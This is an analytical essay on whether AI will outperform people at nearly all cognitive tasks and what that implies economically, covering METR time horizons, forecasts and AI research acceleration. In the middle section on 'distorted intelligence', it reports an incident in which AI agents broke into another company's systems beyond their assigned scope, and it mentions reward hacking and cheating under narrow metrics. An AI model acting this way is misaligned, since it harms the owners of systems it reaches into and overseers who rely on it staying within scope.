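# Reasoning from Superhuman AI to Economic and Social Change

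## Stating the claim precisely

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems and draft legal documents, and people disagree sharply about what this will do to the economy. Much of the disagreement concerns an argument with a single starting assumption: AI will outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning the ones people do mainly by thinking, reading, writing, calculating or deciding. That assumption is the premise. From it, company heads, forecasters and campaigners reason to mass unemployment, or very fast growth, or an emergency that calls for new laws. Spelled out, the argument runs:

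1. AI will outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. This will happen soon.
3. AI will then take over the tasks people now do at work, and after that whole jobs.
4. Output, wages and institutions will change fast.
5. So governments, firms and schools must act now.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, covered most of this in one essay in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years and the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also defended a new tax and warned billionaires that if they opposed a good version, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

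The middle of the argument uses several terms from economics. A task is one kind of work, such as reading a scan. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Automation means that AI does a task alone; augmentation means that a person still does it, with AI's help. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives an example of each from earlier technology. Machinery eliminated the jobs of telephone switchboard operators, whereas the internet let the blog's author check many more cited articles by looking them up from a desk instead of walking into the library stacks. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. If national income is 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 percent. If AI raises income to 120 and workers still receive 60, the share drops to 50 percent, even though workers' total pay has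 not fallen.

Each step of the argument can fail even if the others hold. AI might surpass people at everything, but only in forty years, in which case little is urgent. Or it might surpass them soon and still leave most of them employed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the prospect of AI that improves itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work". Adoption could also take time. Amodei, in a remark that Lockwood collects, allowed one to five years for such a capability to spread into white-collar jobs. Finally, a forecast can be right while a law proposed because of it is useless.

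The conclusion can also be true even if a step in the argument fails. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, describes five imagined futures for testing policy. In Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030 but still displaces a considerable number of workers. In two others, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear in Augmented Growth, while a large proportion of cognitive workers lose their jobs in Transformation Economy. The report assigns no likelihoods to the scenarios, so they are not evidence of what will happen. They do show that specialists who worked through the combinations found it coherent for employment to differ at the same level of capability.

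### Five versions of the premise

In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagined a machine that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, along with book-learning, so the bar is very high. Wilks (2019) quotes a weaker definition from Bostrom, which requires superiority only "across many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom conceded it was vague. A machine could meet the weaker definition and still be worse than humans in some domains, so a great deal of human employment could remain.

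OpenAI's 2018 charter set a more commercial standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economic value. OpenAI has also moved away from the idea of AGI somewhat. Its newer principles give more space to present-day issues than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

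In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Hundreds of scientists, leaders and public figures signed it, according to a signatory writing in Asia Times. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A paragraph of context below this demand defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories attribute the goal of building it to AI companies, but do not predict that the companies will succeed.

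In a Wall Street Journal interview in Davos in January 2025, quoted by Windows Central, Amodei said he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost everything", perhaps by 2027 and probably not much later. People who repeat the phrase usually leave out his next sentence, "And then eventually better than all humans at everything, even robotics." So "almost everything" seems to exclude most physical work. Amodei's later *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the system more fully, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and equipped with all the interfaces of a person who works virtually, including a keyboard, a mouse, video and internet access.

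The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has the most careful wording. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, must match or beat the leading human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The test in a footnote is whether the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States if it appeared today with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

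| Wording | Compared with | Over which tasks | Cost and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, superintelligence | The best human brains, by a wide margin | Every significant cognitive domain | Unspecified |
| OpenAI, AGI | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Highly autonomous; no cost |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans, by a significant margin | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Unspecified |
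| Amodei in Windows Central | Almost all humans | Almost everything, robotics later | Unspecified |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks; 95 percent of US remote jobs | Full automation, within a limit on computing power |

### What a precise statement has to settle

An AI that beats the median paralegal may fall well short of the best one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) grades performance on a single class of problems. Par-human performance is about as good as most people's, weakly superhuman performance is "better than all the humans most of the time", and strongly superhuman performance beats everyone by a significant margin. "The median professional" also needs a definition. For a milestone higher than TED-AI, the AI Futures Project uses the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admission test,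 had trained for the profession. Without a definition like this, the same AI could beat the median professional in a large, open profession but not in a small, selective one.

Four of the five wordings don't mention cost, though no firm will replace an employee with a system that costs ten times the salary. The fifth, from the AI Futures Project, does set a limit. A TED-AI must be able to do any tenth of the jobs in question using half of the country's AI computing power, but it need not do all of them at once. If a system only just meets that test, and computing needs rise in proportion to the number of jobs, all the AI hardware in the United States would cover about a fifth of the jobs. The definition could therefore be met before there was enough hardware to replace workers in the other four-fifths.

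Reliability also matters. If a piece of work takes ten steps, and an AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes the whole without a mistake about 35 percent of the time. Someone who counts steps may call that system excellent even though it usually fails to give a client finished work without mistakes. Success rates are also changing quickly. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) set Amodei's phrase against the finding that AI still failed at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects. The same notice cites evidence from METR, a group that tests AI systems, that success rates can climb from near zero to near certainty within a few years. If the failure rate dropped to 60 percent, that would be an enormous gain, but the AI would still fail at more than half of the projects.

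Independence matters because a system that needs a person to set its goals and check its results is augmenting that person, however capable the system is. OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy in its definition of AGI. The claim that AI "outperforms humans" with a specialist helping it is different and much easier to satisfy.

The range of tasks is the hardest part to state precisely, since every version has a qualifier such as "most", "almost", "essentially" or "virtually". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objected to a definition of AGI because it left "virtually" without an operational meaning. The 95 percent test partly answers this objection, but the percentage depends on what is counted. If AI can do nineteen of a job's twenty tasks, but the last one fills half the working week, AI can do 95 percent of the job by number of tasks and 50 percent by hours.

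The claim also has to specify whether it covers physical work. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so on a natural reading OpenAI's definition includes them, while the cognitive versions don't. The AI Futures Project restricts its test to remote jobs, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser shorthand, describing TED-AIs as systems that "can automate all white-collar work". That phrase also covers white-collar jobs that can't be done from home, such as a head teacher's.

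The wording of a question can shift expert forecasts by decades. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about future milestones. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task was 2047, and for all human occupations becoming fully automatable it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Either the researchers saw some obstacle between tasks and occupations or, more likely, many of them had no settled view and their answers depended on the phrasing.

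### One occupation under two readings

Jason Furman used to run the Council of Economic Advisers, a small in-house think tank for the President of the United States. In October 2026 he told a journalist that if he had to choose between twenty staff members with current or future doctorates and the AI systems of the day, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman (2026) answered them in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* with a stronger claim, that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of thirty-five did.

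The claim that AI outperforms White House economists could mean that AI, directed and checked by experienced people, does better than junior staff at the kinds of memo and report the Council of Economic Advisers has produced in the past. On Furman's account, this is already true, and some twenty-five of thirty-five posts, about 70 percent, are no longer needed to produce that output.

The claim fails if it instead compares AI with the person in charge, requires AI to work alone, and includes deciding what the council should do next, because ten people are still at the council. Furman treats choosing future work as a different and more important question than reproducing past work. A stricter reader could also include the in-person briefings economists give officials, which no test based on remote jobs would cover.

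The technology is the same in those two paragraphs. Furman's estimate is one insider's judgement, in an essay that by its own description has almost no data, and Furman claims only that the view is "not so obviously wrong". The example would still work even if the right number of people were twenty.

### What would follow, and whether it will happen

"If AI could do all cognitive work better and more cheaply than people, wages would fall" is a conditional statement, while "AI will be able to do so by 2030" is a forecast. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and people who seem to be on the same side often hold different combinations of views on the two.

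Bostrom's 2009 essay is nearly all conditional. He describes what superintelligence could do, and says nobody could yet tell whether it was a couple of decades or centuries away. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and well-known sceptic about AI's near-term effect on growth, also accepts an important conditional. He told Fortune (2026) in June that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". His doubt is about whether AI will get that far, while Narayanan's is about what a laboratory breakthrough would do to employment.

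The distinction matters because two sceptics can give economic upheaval the same low probability for different reasons. Suppose one gives the premise a 5 percent chance of holding by some date, and gives upheaval a 90 percent chance if it does. The other gives the premise a 60 percent chance, but gives upheaval only a 7.5 percent chance if it holds. Both put the probability of upheaval by that route at 4.5 percent. A striking new AI model should change the first sceptic's estimate a lot and the second's very little, while a year of mass layoffs at firms that had adopted AI would do the reverse.

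Moving from a forecast to a policy also requires assumptions. Lifland and colleagues forecast a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. They call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development if an AI that can replace all human AI researchers is coming in 2027. That urgency also depends on the beliefs that companies are not on track to make such a system pursue the goals they intend, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Someone could accept the forecast, reject both beliefs, and want a different policy.

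Other calls for action depend on much weaker claims. The economist Roger Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, regards all current predictions of AI's disruptive social impact as "informed speculation", but still wants people to study the possible harms before it is too late to avert them. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*, reported that more than 200 researchers and executives signed a joint statement in July 2026 that AI *could* transform the economy significantly and rapidly. Signing it, as Acemoglu did, does not require believing that the change will come by any particular date.

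### Whether intelligence is one scale

All of this assumes that AI can surpass people in overall intelligence. Acemoglu has long disputed this idea. In *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, he called it a mistake to assume that machine and human intelligence are fundamentally similar. People form hypotheses from a few examples and refine them with others, while AI models need enormous training sets and excel at finding patterns. Psychology offers some support for dividing intelligence into distinct abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this for human cognition, following a theory that grew out of about a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. If AI is ahead on some abilities and behind on others, there may never be a moment when it surpasses people overall.

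In the autumn of 2026, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026) sharpened the objection by arguing that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence". They rely on reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. The scores are based on user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results, which are poor stand-ins for what people want. To improve a model at coding or law, a company adjusts the numerical settings of the entire model, although it could build a separate system for that field. Each round of training may therefore add a skill but also distort the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee.

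Acemoglu's main evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing an assigned goal. In one entry of their reasoning log, the agents acknowledged that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu concludes that such models are a "brittle house of cards" and not on a path to superintelligence, though he admits that they are too complex for anyone to know for sure.

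Acemoglu then posted a series of questions on Twitter, beginning with whether the problem is superintelligence or distorted intelligence. Acemoglu pointed out that plants and insects pursue goals with little supervision, but nobody calls that intelligence in the general sense, which is "general-purpose and holistic" and fits its environment. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) collected the questions and replies to each in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

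Gans concedes that a person always chooses the objective a model learns to pursue, so it is fair to ask whose preferences went into it. But he rejects the choice between the two kinds of intelligence, and says the cases Acemoglu describes are "super AND distorted". Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else also involves immense ability serving a badly chosen goal. Gans and Acemoglu also disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine models to clearly defined domains. Gans thinks that would have prevented most of the uses people have since found for AI, and would rather deal with failures as they appear, much as people have learned to manage one another's distortions.

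Gans seems right about the logic. A system can be highly capable and still have a bad goal, and a successful break-in is poor evidence of weakness. But Gans's reply does not refute Acemoglu's other conjecture, that training on narrow scores damages performance elsewhere. If that is true, tests should eventually reveal tasks at which the retrained models have become worse.

This suggests that the best defence of the premise is to drop the single scale. The premise requires only that AI do better than people at one task after another. Yudkowsky defines superintelligence in this way, domain by domain, and allows for tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, a machine can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but it cannot beat a competent person. A firm that buys tax returns wants them to be correct and cheap, and it can check both without a theory of intelligence.

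But a task-by-task defence of the premise must also cover tasks that rarely appear in a job description, such as noticing that an assigned goal is no longer proper to pursue, or Furman's problem of what to work on next. And without a single scale, success at one task is weak evidence about another. Someone who defends the premise this way can't infer from a mathematics prize that AI will be good at running a school, and has to test it on running schools. OpenAI calls its systems "spikey", with serious weaknesses beside their victories in intellectual competitions, and in the same sentence judges them closer to "80% of the way to an AI researcher" than to 20 percent. Such a percentage presupposes a single scale of progress.

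## Extending trends in AI capability

Nobody can test an AI that doesn't exist yet, so the case for the premise rests mainly on measuring how fast AI has improved and extrapolating the trend. Forecasters need a scale with no maximum for this, but most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, stop at 100 percent. METR instead grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

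METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople frequently post screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

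### How METR computes a time horizon

For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that there are usually about four attempts per task. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

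Next, the AI attempts each task six times. It works alone, using tools such as one for running code, within limits on time and the amount of text it generates. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

METR then fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from a task's human time. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

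log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher a, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which makes the left-hand side zero. If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, log₂(t) is 7 at the 50 percent horizon, so the horizon is 128 minutes. The same curve gives an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes and a 23 percent chance of success on a task of eight and a half hours.

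Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a vertical axis where every doubling takes the same space, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates play no part in fitting the curves. METR therefore found the exponential growth rather than building it into the method.

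People often misread the horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time an AI spends on them. An AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

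The curve also does not show how long an AI can work before it goes wrong. It would show this only if the start of a long task were like a short task, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a controlled experiment on two open models, found that the two differed.

### From seven months to 3.6 months

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. At the time, the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That figure is now out of date, though many people still quote it.

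In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released from 2023 on, and from 109 days to 89 for those released from 2024 on.

Some of that apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. On the new set, the measured time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, although the models hadn't changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two sets share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

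The new tasks soon became too easy for the strongest models too. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, which already allowed for some recent acceleration. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, found the forecast much too conservative, since METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were too few long tasks to tell strong models apart, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

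The current figures come from METR's update of November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on work that required judgment.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, had already put growth at tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, and that the boost from this would fade once such training made up a sizable share of their spending. The November figure shows no slowdown so far, but it comes from a line fitted through many months of models,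 which would be slow to reveal one.

### From a week's work to a year's

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a working year, would require a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings (log₂(50) ≈ 5.6). That would take about 20 months at the November rate and about 40 months at the old one. Using METR's January figures would produce different estimates.

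| Doubling time | Source | Time from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, March 2025 | 40 months |
| 196 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2019 | 36 months |
| 131 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 24 months |
| 89 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 16 months |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 20 months |

The three January rows come from a single publication and differ only in which models the trend line is fitted to. That choice more than doubles the projected wait, so anyone who quotes a date from METR's chart should also give the trend's starting year.

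If the 20-month answer is right, AI would succeed at about half of year-long tasks of the kind METR uses, which is far from doing half of all jobs. The people METR times are like new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project, and an experienced employee would need less time for the same work. The tasks come mostly from three technical fields, and METR expects time horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also much cleaner than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and is rarely scored by a program. AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

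Another problem with the comparison is that few jobs contain a 2,000-hour task. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A year's work in an accounts office also consists mostly of separate short tasks, so an AI with a horizon of a few hours in bookkeeping might manage most of it. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon in software might still be bad at persuading a supplier to correct an invoice.

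### How much the line can bear

Other curves also fit METR's data. In 2025 METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, but curves closer to an exponential are harder to rule out. For example, if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 40 to 2,000 hours in 16 months, compared with 20 months if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent more time than the one before, the same growth takes 26 months.

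For the first three doublings, both of these curves stay within about a month of the steady one, too close to tell apart with confidence intervals like the one for Opus 4.6. They separate quickly past 2,000 hours, where a further 50-fold increase takes nine months on the accelerating curve and 44 months on the slowing one.

Growth could also level off. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because its data show no sign of slowing, and because fitting such a curve to only its early part can produce "wildly different asymptotes", where tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but there could still be a ceiling, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential.

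The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for this. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raises them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. This is to be expected, since if every horizon is twice as long as METR thought, all the points on the chart move up by the same distance and the slope doesn't change.

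An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, raise a different problem, which is that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty barely increased between about two and 30 minutes. It was therefore much easier for AI to go from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method was also better than a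 version of METR's at predicting results on tasks it hadn't seen, on all twelve measures they used.

They don't dispute the exponential trend so far. When they plotted a direct estimate of each AI's ability instead of its time horizon, and rescaled it, the result looked almost identical to METR's chart. Their concern is whether the trend will continue. Their tasks went up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty stays flat for part of the range from 40 to 2,000 hours, AI could cross that part almost at once. If it rises more steeply, progress that would otherwise take 20 months could take many years.

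Gregory Lewis goes further in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, arguing that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. A small gain in score might reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. For something like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less. So a straight line on a chart might correspond to a very uneven change in what AI can do for people. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans is an attempt to supply the missing unit. Given Nguyen and Fithian's results, this unit seems usable for software tasks of up to about a day, but untested for tasks that take a year.

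### A wider sample of work

For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), MIT FutureTech collected thousands of tasks from across the labour market and had workers rate AI's output. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent in just over a year. The study projects a success rate of 88 to 97 percent by 2030, at a minimally sufficient level of quality.

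A rough calculation shows where a projection like this comes from. When the success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent, the odds of success rose from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1. If the odds grow by the same proportion four more times, they reach nearly 14:1, which is a success rate of 93 percent. The MIT projection, like METR's, assumes that a trend continues, but it shows AI becoming steadily more dependable at a very wide range of tasks, whereas METR's shows AI moving on to longer and longer tasks.

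The difference arises because the time humans need for a task predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks but, as Nguyen and Fithian note, poorly in the MIT data. When task length predicts success poorly, a time horizon can be very misleading. Raising the success rate from 60 to 70 percent adds 0.44 to the log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, this improvement lengthens the 50 percent horizon by two-thirds. If they fall by only 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 21.

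The MIT figures are the better guide to ordinary office work, since they come from such work and people judged the results. They also suggest a broad change within a few years. But even if the projection comes true, it won't establish the premise, because an AI that produces minimally sufficient work nine times out of ten could be very useful and still be worse than the people who do the job now.

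### When AI speeds up AI research

All these projections assume that whatever drove progress in the past will continue at a similar pace. That assumption could fail if AI takes over the research that improves AI.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI R&D had accelerated at Anthropic. Its main result, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The twofold estimate has some support from AECI, an index of benchmark scores on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025. The cause is much less certain. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration,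 but according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), it had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, and it cautions that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves weight because the people who made it saw the data, but it covers only one company, and readers have to take the part about AI's contribution largely on trust.

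Whether a faster pace leads to a still faster one depends on a feedback loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes how it works:

1. A more capable AI does more and better research work.
2. This adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces a more capable AI.

Progress keeps accelerating if a 10 percent gain in capability feeds back to produce an 11 percent gain, but the effect fades if it produces only 9 percent. Davidson now thinks step 1 is much stronger than expected, but is less sure about step 2. A twofold speed-up has already happened without a shortage of computing power preventing it, which rules out the strictest version of some economists' bottleneck argument. A shortage could still limit progress later, and some improvements may only appear when companies train at a larger scale.

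Davidson also argues that sceptics who accept that progress has sped up have to revise one of the steps upwards. If AI didn't cause the recent acceleration, something else did, so progress must be easier to make than people thought, which strengthens step 3.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive. In the earlier example, compounding means that each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas a shortage of computing power would make each one take longer.

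Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project made the most detailed attempt to turn these trends into a forecast. They focus on a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly defined as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the team, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In the same revision, they put the chance of TED-AI, the system that could automate nearly all remote jobs, arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

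METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI by itself makes progress 1.7 times faster. (If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, its share is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7.) This would put AI research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up research by less than this, because research also needs computing power.

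The group then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing and designing experiments) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
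| Extend the gain in software research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods depend on METR's report or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either source would shift multiple dates together. The full model is also sensitive to its inputs, and it gave later dates once the group added an estimate of how fast progress was in May.

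The group's model had also just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November 2026. The group looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusions. The model had underestimated the speedup, so its error doesn't support the view that AI will stall. But it's hard to put much confidence in a date from February to December 2027 when nobody knows which part of the model needed fixing.

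OpenAI is developing the same kind of system and describes its effects more cautiously. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the number of code contributions and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks and its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its target for a full automated AI researcher is March 2028.

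### Whether progress on verifiable tasks carries over

A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked quickly and easily, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so it suits these tasks best, and coding and mathematics have benefited most. The tasks in METR's original set are also verifiable. If AI is improving much more slowly at all other tasks, METR's chart could be accurate and still provide little evidence about the premise.

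*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tests in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted fast timelines, said this was no surprise.

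Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the usual extrapolations are wrong. Naam converts models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into the time horizons they would imply on METR's chart, then compares these with data that OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside the two companies. For matching models at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon implied by the benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

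For the best models as of September 1, the gap is larger still. Their implied horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. AI could therefore do, with 80 percent reliability, real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

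OpenAI accepts that there is a gap. In November it published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its agents still perform unevenly. According to Newsroom America, the company found that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what this finding means.

Some of Naam's gap probably comes from the comparison itself. The 26.7 hours was converted from another index, not measured directly. METR's human times come from people new to the project, and OpenAI's own staff would be faster. Some real assignments may also be impossible, and if a quarter of them were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would succeed at only 75 percent and never reach the 80 percent mark. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

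Impossible tasks would not explain the slow *growth*, though. If their share is below a fifth and stays the same, they shorten the horizon without changing its doubling time. A better explanation might be that OpenAI's researchers kept changing the tasks they assigned. The company's September report describes agents taking on increasingly complex work over the year, and if a typical one-hour task was harder in October than in June, the internal horizon would understate the improvement. The data also cover only four months. I think Naam is right that the benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can reliably do inside these companies, but I think the claim about growth needs more evidence.

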